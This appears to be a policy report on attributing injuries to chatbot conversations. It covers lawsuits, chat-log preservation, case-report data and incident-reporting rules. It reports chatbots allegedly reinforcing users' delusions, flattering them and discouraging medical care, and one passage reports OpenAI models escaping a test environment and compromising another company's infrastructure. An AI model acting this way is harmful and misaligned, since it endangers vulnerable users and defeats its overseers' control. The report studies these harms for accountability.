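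OpenAI has publicly replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor or a substitute for one, and that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. This is true but doesn't answer the claim, because a chatbot can be a substantial factor in an injury without being the only cause. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* lists eight legal claims in the lawsuit, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them. It is also unclear whether the case has joined the coordinated group in San Francisco.

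### Logs that one side doesn't have

Relatives often depend on the chatbot's maker for the chat logs. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI that December and complained that the company had declined to provide his full chat history. Until it does, the estate has to rely largely on the parts Soelberg posted online, which he is unlikely to have chosen to help establish whether the chats contributed to the killing.

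Police can hold the evidence too. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, is one of the plaintiffs in the San Francisco group. Focal News reports that investigators examined the boy's devices and left the family without information for three months. Habib says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. That count doesn't show who used the words first, though the full log could. The boy had been reading about a Stoic philosopher, so he may have introduced them himself.

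Plaintiffs and companies that expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If one side deliberately destroys chats to keep them out of a federal case, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the chats were unfavourable to that side. This discourages people from destroying evidence but cannot recover what the chatbot wrote, so a verdict based on the presumption is much weaker evidence for an attribution than one based on the log.

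### Rulings, verdicts and settlements

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have decided, after hearing the evidence, whether a chatbot conversation caused a user's injury. Some procedural rulings can be mistaken for such a decision. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to pause a second lawsuit over the Soelberg deaths, but he was deciding only whether two cases could run at the same time. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter". The difference between the two cases still matters for attribution, because a conversation could contribute to a killing without contributing to the suicide that followed, or the reverse.

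The most comparable verdicts concern social media. In March 2026, courts in New Mexico and California found prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). These verdicts suggest that juries will accept that an app can injure someone, but they are not evidence that chatbots injure people or that one injured a particular user.

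A settlement establishes nothing about cause, because the parties agree on a payment and not on what happened. Suppose a company thinks it has a 20% chance of losing $10 million at trial, and the trial would cost it $1.5 million in legal fees. Its expected cost of going to court is

0.2 × $10 million + $1.5 million = $3.5 million

A defendant could save money by settling for $3 million even if it thinks the plaintiff would probably lose. It might pay more to avoid bad publicity or having to hand over internal documents. Plaintiffs may also settle for reasons unrelated to the strength of their evidence, such as needing money or not wanting to hear a child's last messages read out in court.

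In R.K.C.'s lawsuit over social media, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and his lawyers dropped the claim against Meta because they worried about putting him through a long trial. No jury decided whether any of the apps had harmed him, so neither the settlements nor the dropped claim is a finding about harm.

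## Which records and disclosures would improve attribution

A court can order a company to produce a chat, but only after somebody sues, and part of the record may have disappeared by then. Most of the evidence needed for attribution is easy to collect in the days after an injury but hard to recover a year later. The doctor or nurse who treats the patient is usually best placed to collect it.

### The first days in hospital

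Clinicians should ask early where the patient got the idea for what they did, and write down the question and the answer. If the patient doesn't mention a chatbot, a follow-up can name several sources (friends, websites, videos, AI) so that none of them sounds like the expected answer. If staff asked every new patient these questions, a medical record that doesn't mention a chatbot would also be some evidence that none was involved.

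The next step is to save the chat. The patient can request an export of the whole account while a staff member watches, and the hospital can keep the original file with a note of the date. A hash, a short code computed from the file, would let later readers check that nobody has edited it, because changing even one character produces a different code. Screenshots of the settings, saved memories and any custom instructions are worth taking on the same day, since these can change. The patient's search history for the same weeks can show which other sources they consulted.

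Consent is difficult when the patient is psychotic. A man who thinks his neighbour is poisoning him may see a request for his private chats as part of the plot, and a man under an involuntary hold may not feel free to refuse. It helps if staff first ask him only to keep his chats, or to make a copy that stays with him, and then ask to read them once he has recovered. The bromide patient spent three weeks in hospital and explained himself as he improved, so his doctors might have had time for both steps. If the treatment plan involves deleting the chats, as it did for the young man who talked to "Noah", someone should offer to make a copy first.

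A full chat history usually contains far more than a doctor needs, including other people's private information. The hospital should store it outside the ordinary medical record, because many staff can open that record. A reader can start with the conversation in question, then search the rest of the history for the same subject, and state in the case report how much they read.

### A minimum data set for a case report

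Existing guidelines for case reports have no items for documenting a chatbot conversation. The list below would add them, and each item supports one of the five links.

| What to record | Link |
|---|---|
| Who first mentioned the chatbot, when, and in answer to what question | 1. The conversation took place |
| Date and time of the conversation, and whether it came before the act | 1. The conversation took place |
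| Product, model version, and how the investigator knows the version | 2. The chatbot said the thing alleged |
| The user's question and the full reply, or the reason nobody could read them | 2. The chatbot said the thing alleged |
| Memory, custom instructions and any character the user had chosen | 2. The chatbot said the thing alleged |
| How the investigator got the record, how much they read, and any known deletions | 2. The chatbot said the thing alleged |
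| What the user wrote or did straight after the reply | 3. The person relied on it |
| Other sources the user consulted, and when | 3. The person relied on it |
| The act itself, with amounts and dates | 4. The act or belief produced the injury |
| Test results, diagnosis and other causes considered | 4. The act or belief produced the injury |
| Sleep, drugs, symptoms and plans before the first relevant message | 5. Less likely or less severe otherwise |
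| What the person did in the same situation before | 5. Less likely or less severe otherwise |
| What a web search for the same question returns | 5. Less likely or less severe otherwise |

Most of the conversation items fit in a short paragraph. Ana's doctor might write: "The patient mentioned a chatbot when we asked why she took two tablets. We watched her export her account two days later and read the only conversation about her tablets, which began at 07:52 on the day she fell. The reply advised taking two. At 08:10 she texted her sister that she was about to take two. She had missed a tablet twice the year before, and both times she took only one the next day. She says she has deleted nothing."

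Authors who leave the exact date out of the published version for privacy can keep it on file with the conversation's identifier and, if the patient agrees, give both to the company or a regulator. Without these details, the company has little chance of finding the right chat.

### What only the company holds

An export leaves out several records that the company may still have. The most useful is the exact model version, because re-querying the wrong version can mislead. The company's hidden instructions to the model also matter for re-querying, and for assigning blame, since they may explain why a chatbot flattered a user or failed to warn them. The company may be able to reconstruct which memories the software supplied on the day of the conversation, whereas the user's settings page shows only the current ones. The company may also have chats that the user deleted.

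Safety flags are the results of automated checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, and are only guesses made without anyone examining the person. They are mainly useful for assigning blame, because they show what the company could have known, but they can also help establish the order of events. If a system first flagged possible mania on Tuesday and the chatbot first endorsed the delusion on Thursday, the endorsement probably did not start the illness.

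Companies could disclose much of this without revealing anything about other users. Each reply in an export could include the time, the exact chatbot version, the memories used and a hash of the hidden instructions. A company worried that publishing its instructions would help people get around its safeguards could keep the text private and show it later to a court or an independent expert, who could check it against the hash.

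Retired models are harder to investigate. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That prevents permanent loss but doesn't give investigators access. A company could run an investigator's prompts on the old model itself and return all the replies, which would be cheaper and safer than reopening the model to the public.

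### How long a chat survives

Providers' deletion rules limit how long investigators have to obtain chat records. According to their help pages in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally removed a chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deleted it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Anthropic could keep chats for up to two years if its checks had flagged them for breaking its rules. Google deleted Gemini chats automatically after 18 months unless the user changed the setting, but kept those that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. All three companies let users export their chats, but OpenAI's download link expired after 24 hours, so a patient without a phone could easily miss it. Companies revise these rules often, so investigators should check the current versions.

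Many injuries take longer than 30 days to develop. The bromide patient consulted ChatGPT, then used bromide for three months. If he had deleted the chat at once, a 30-day rule would have removed OpenAI's copy about two months before he reached hospital.

### Which injuries companies have to report

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) explains that drug manufacturers in the United States must report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers of general-purpose chatbots have much narrower reporting duties, and in most countries they have none.

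| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover an injury from a general chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Probably, if the harm is serious and the model is one of the most capable |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No, except as part of a catastrophe or loss of control |
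| California, SB 243 | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | No individual reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | No, for the same reason as SB 53 |
| UK medical device rules and Yellow Card | In force | Only if the chatbot is a medical device |

The European Commission's *Article 73* has the most detailed causal test. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and suspicion of a causal relationship is enough.

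The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what counts as a causal link, though the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. Under the draft, an incident caused the harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. An injury that came sooner or was worse because of a chatbot should pass this test. The cause can also be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. Serious harm includes any condition that requires a hospital stay, so the bromide patient's illness would qualify.

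However, the draft excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use". A company could argue that nobody expects a user to eat a chemical that the chatbot mentioned for cleaning. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on what the user had asked, which nobody knows in the bromide case.

To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider that is investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance suggests that changing log files could count as altering the system. This requirement could be the most valuable part of the article for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks.

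The main weakness of Article 73 is its limited reach. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. Everyday health advice is not among the uses it lists. But under draft guidelines from May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude the high-risk uses. A general chatbot could therefore come under Article 73 because employers can use it to rank job applicants. It would be odd for a diet injury to become reportable for that reason, and a company could probably avoid it by excluding such uses in its documentation. Injuries involving chatbots that are medical devices fall under the medical device rules instead.

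An injury from a general chatbot in the EU is more likely to reach a regulator through Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track and report serious incidents. Mayer Brown notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

Companies that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to report serious harm to mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, if they establish or reasonably suspect that it caused the harm. They also agree to update unresolved reports at least every four weeks and keep the documentation for at least five years. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must monitor news stories, research papers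 and incident databases for incidents. Their reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

If the bromide case had happened in Lyon, the published report could have triggered this process. But OpenAI would have had no name, date or conversation identifier to help it find the chat, so its report might have added little to what the doctors had already published. The company also decides for itself whether it reasonably suspects its model.

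The incidents that have drawn attention so far concern security. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised part of another company's infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about recent safety incidents. Even if a company reports an injury, outsiders may never hear of it. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for the EU to combine the reports or share them publicly.

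California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of leading developers. Mengesha and colleagues describe the laws as limited to catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Under SB 53, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If fifty unconnected people were each injured after following bad advice from the same chatbot, their injuries would not meet that threshold.

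SB 243 covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that some general chatbots may qualify. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and, from July 2027, to report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports must not identify anyone. A high count could mean that a chatbot has many users in distress or that it is good at referring them to help, and a family could not learn from the count what happened in one conversation.

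Mengesha and colleagues write that as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents. They seem to have overlooked China, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists alongside the EU as having a mandate by July 2025.

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor medical devices on the market and report serious incidents. These duties cover software that counts as a device. *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, gives the example of a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions. Patients and doctors can also report problems through the Yellow Card scheme, which has a service for software and AI.

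The scheme's definition of harm suits chatbots well. According to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, the definition includes an event that "caused (or almost caused) an injury", and the guidance mentions users who fail to seek medical advice because of information from a device. The Swiss patient who stayed at home after consulting ChatGPT fits that description. But ChatGPT would normally be outside the scheme, because software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. OpenAI's terms of service rule out diagnosis and treatment, which helps keep ChatGPT outside the device rules.

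In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) argues that regulators should judge AI companions by their effect on health instead of their makers' intentions. That would close the gap, but regulators would need evidence that a product affects health before they could require the reports that might provide that evidence. One solution is to let regulators require reports when they have only weak evidence, but order recalls only when the evidence is strong.

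### What to report, and how to avoid a flood

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems, including those for drugs, vaccines, aviation, cars and computer security. They recommend legally requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, and having users and smaller companies report other harms voluntarily. Regulators would revise the definitions as they learned more.

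A narrow trigger for reporting makes sense for chatbots at first because automated flags are so common. If OpenAI reported every user it flags each week for possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would file about 33 million reports a year, based on its own weekly estimate. That is 22 times the 1.48 million side-effect reports that the FDA released in 2024. Many would concern the same people, and few would describe an injury. A better trigger would be a death or hospital stay, together with a specific conversation that someone believes contributed to it.

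Voluntary reporting can miss harms. When Pulse asked about AI tools that write up doctors' appointments, the MHRA found no reports about them in the Yellow Card database, although the head of the GPs' professional body said such tools could invent details. Researchers also leave harms out. The MHRA cites a review in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results. Ordinary users, who may not know that a reporting scheme exists, will probably report even less.

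Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. The European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Some of the American systems go further. Pilots who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, for instance, get protection from civil liability and from some penalties, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

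Giving chatbot companies the same protection would be risky because a company might be able to keep the best evidence, the chat itself, from a court by attaching it to a report. The law could protect the report, including the company's frank opinion of what went wrong, while still giving the injured person's lawyers access to the chat, the version records and the safety flags.

Small developers can fairly complain about cost, since a three-person company can't afford an investigations department. But exempting them completely would leave out many companion apps, some of which may carry more risk than a large general chatbot. If a small app runs on a large developer's model, only the developer knows the model version, and only the app company knows who the user was and what instructions the character had. A reasonable minimum would be for the small company to keep dated copies of its instructions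 and version settings, which are short text files, and to fill out a standard form after a severe injury.

### Sharing data with researchers

Moore and colleagues had to recruit their 19 participants themselves, although chatbot companies have records of far more people in similar trouble. They propose that these companies share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They also want the data to include borderline cases, in which the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm.

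The borderline cases are the best part of the proposal, because they could supply some of the comparison group that the study of 19 users lacked. But a company usually doesn't know which users stayed well, because someone who stops writing may have recovered, gone into hospital or switched to another chatbot.

Anonymising chats makes attribution harder, because once a company has removed every identifier, nobody can match a chat to a hospital record. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee when a person has written thousands of messages about their life. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs and still decided not to release them in full.

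### Who should keep the chats

The simplest way to preserve evidence would be to require companies to keep every chat for several years, including those that users delete. A 2025 court order in a copyright case showed that a company can suspend deletion. It required OpenAI to preserve deleted chats and lasted several months.

As a permanent rule, keeping deleted chats would do more harm than good. At the rate of psychosis in the English study, a company would have to keep the deleted chats of about 3,200 people for a year to include one person who had a first episode, and that person's chats might be irrelevant. All 3,200 would lose the ability to erase what they wrote. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. If they thought officials or lawyers could read their chats years later, some would stop asking for help, and others would leave out facts that a safe answer depends on.

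Letting users preserve the records themselves would avoid most of this. A user who suspected harm could press a button to preserve a copy of the conversation, any deleted chats still on the company's systems, the saved memories, the model version and the hidden instructions. Nobody would read the copy until the user released it. A doctor could suggest this on the first day in hospital, and the family of someone who had died could ask for the records to be preserved temporarily while a court decided whether to give them access.

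The button would miss people who never connect their injury with a chatbot, and people too ill to press it. It also wouldn't help if the company had already erased the chat. Companies could let users opt in to a longer grace period, in which deleted chats stay recoverable for six months, but many of the people who most need it would not opt in.

A frozen copy that stays with the company has another weakness, because the company may later be a defendant. An independent custodian could hold it instead. Aviation has a partial model in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs in collaboration with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA makes only anonymised reports available. On a smaller scale, the Human Line Project removed identifiers from some of the logs before Moore and colleagues saw them.

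Unlike anonymised sharing, a chatbot custodian could, with the patient's consent, match the chat to the medical record and then answer a specific question without releasing either. The bromide patient's doctors, for example, needed to know only what he had asked, what ChatGPT had replied, and whether the reply mentioned cleaning. The custodian could answer in three sentences and leave the rest of his chats unread.

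Such an archive would be an obvious target for hackers and lawyers. It would need legal protection against demands for chats that the user had not released, and funding that companies could not withdraw after an unwelcome finding. These are good reasons to start small, with deaths and hospital stays that the user or family has asked to have investigated. A pilot with a few hundred cases would also show how often companies can find the right chat, which nobody outside the companies knows.
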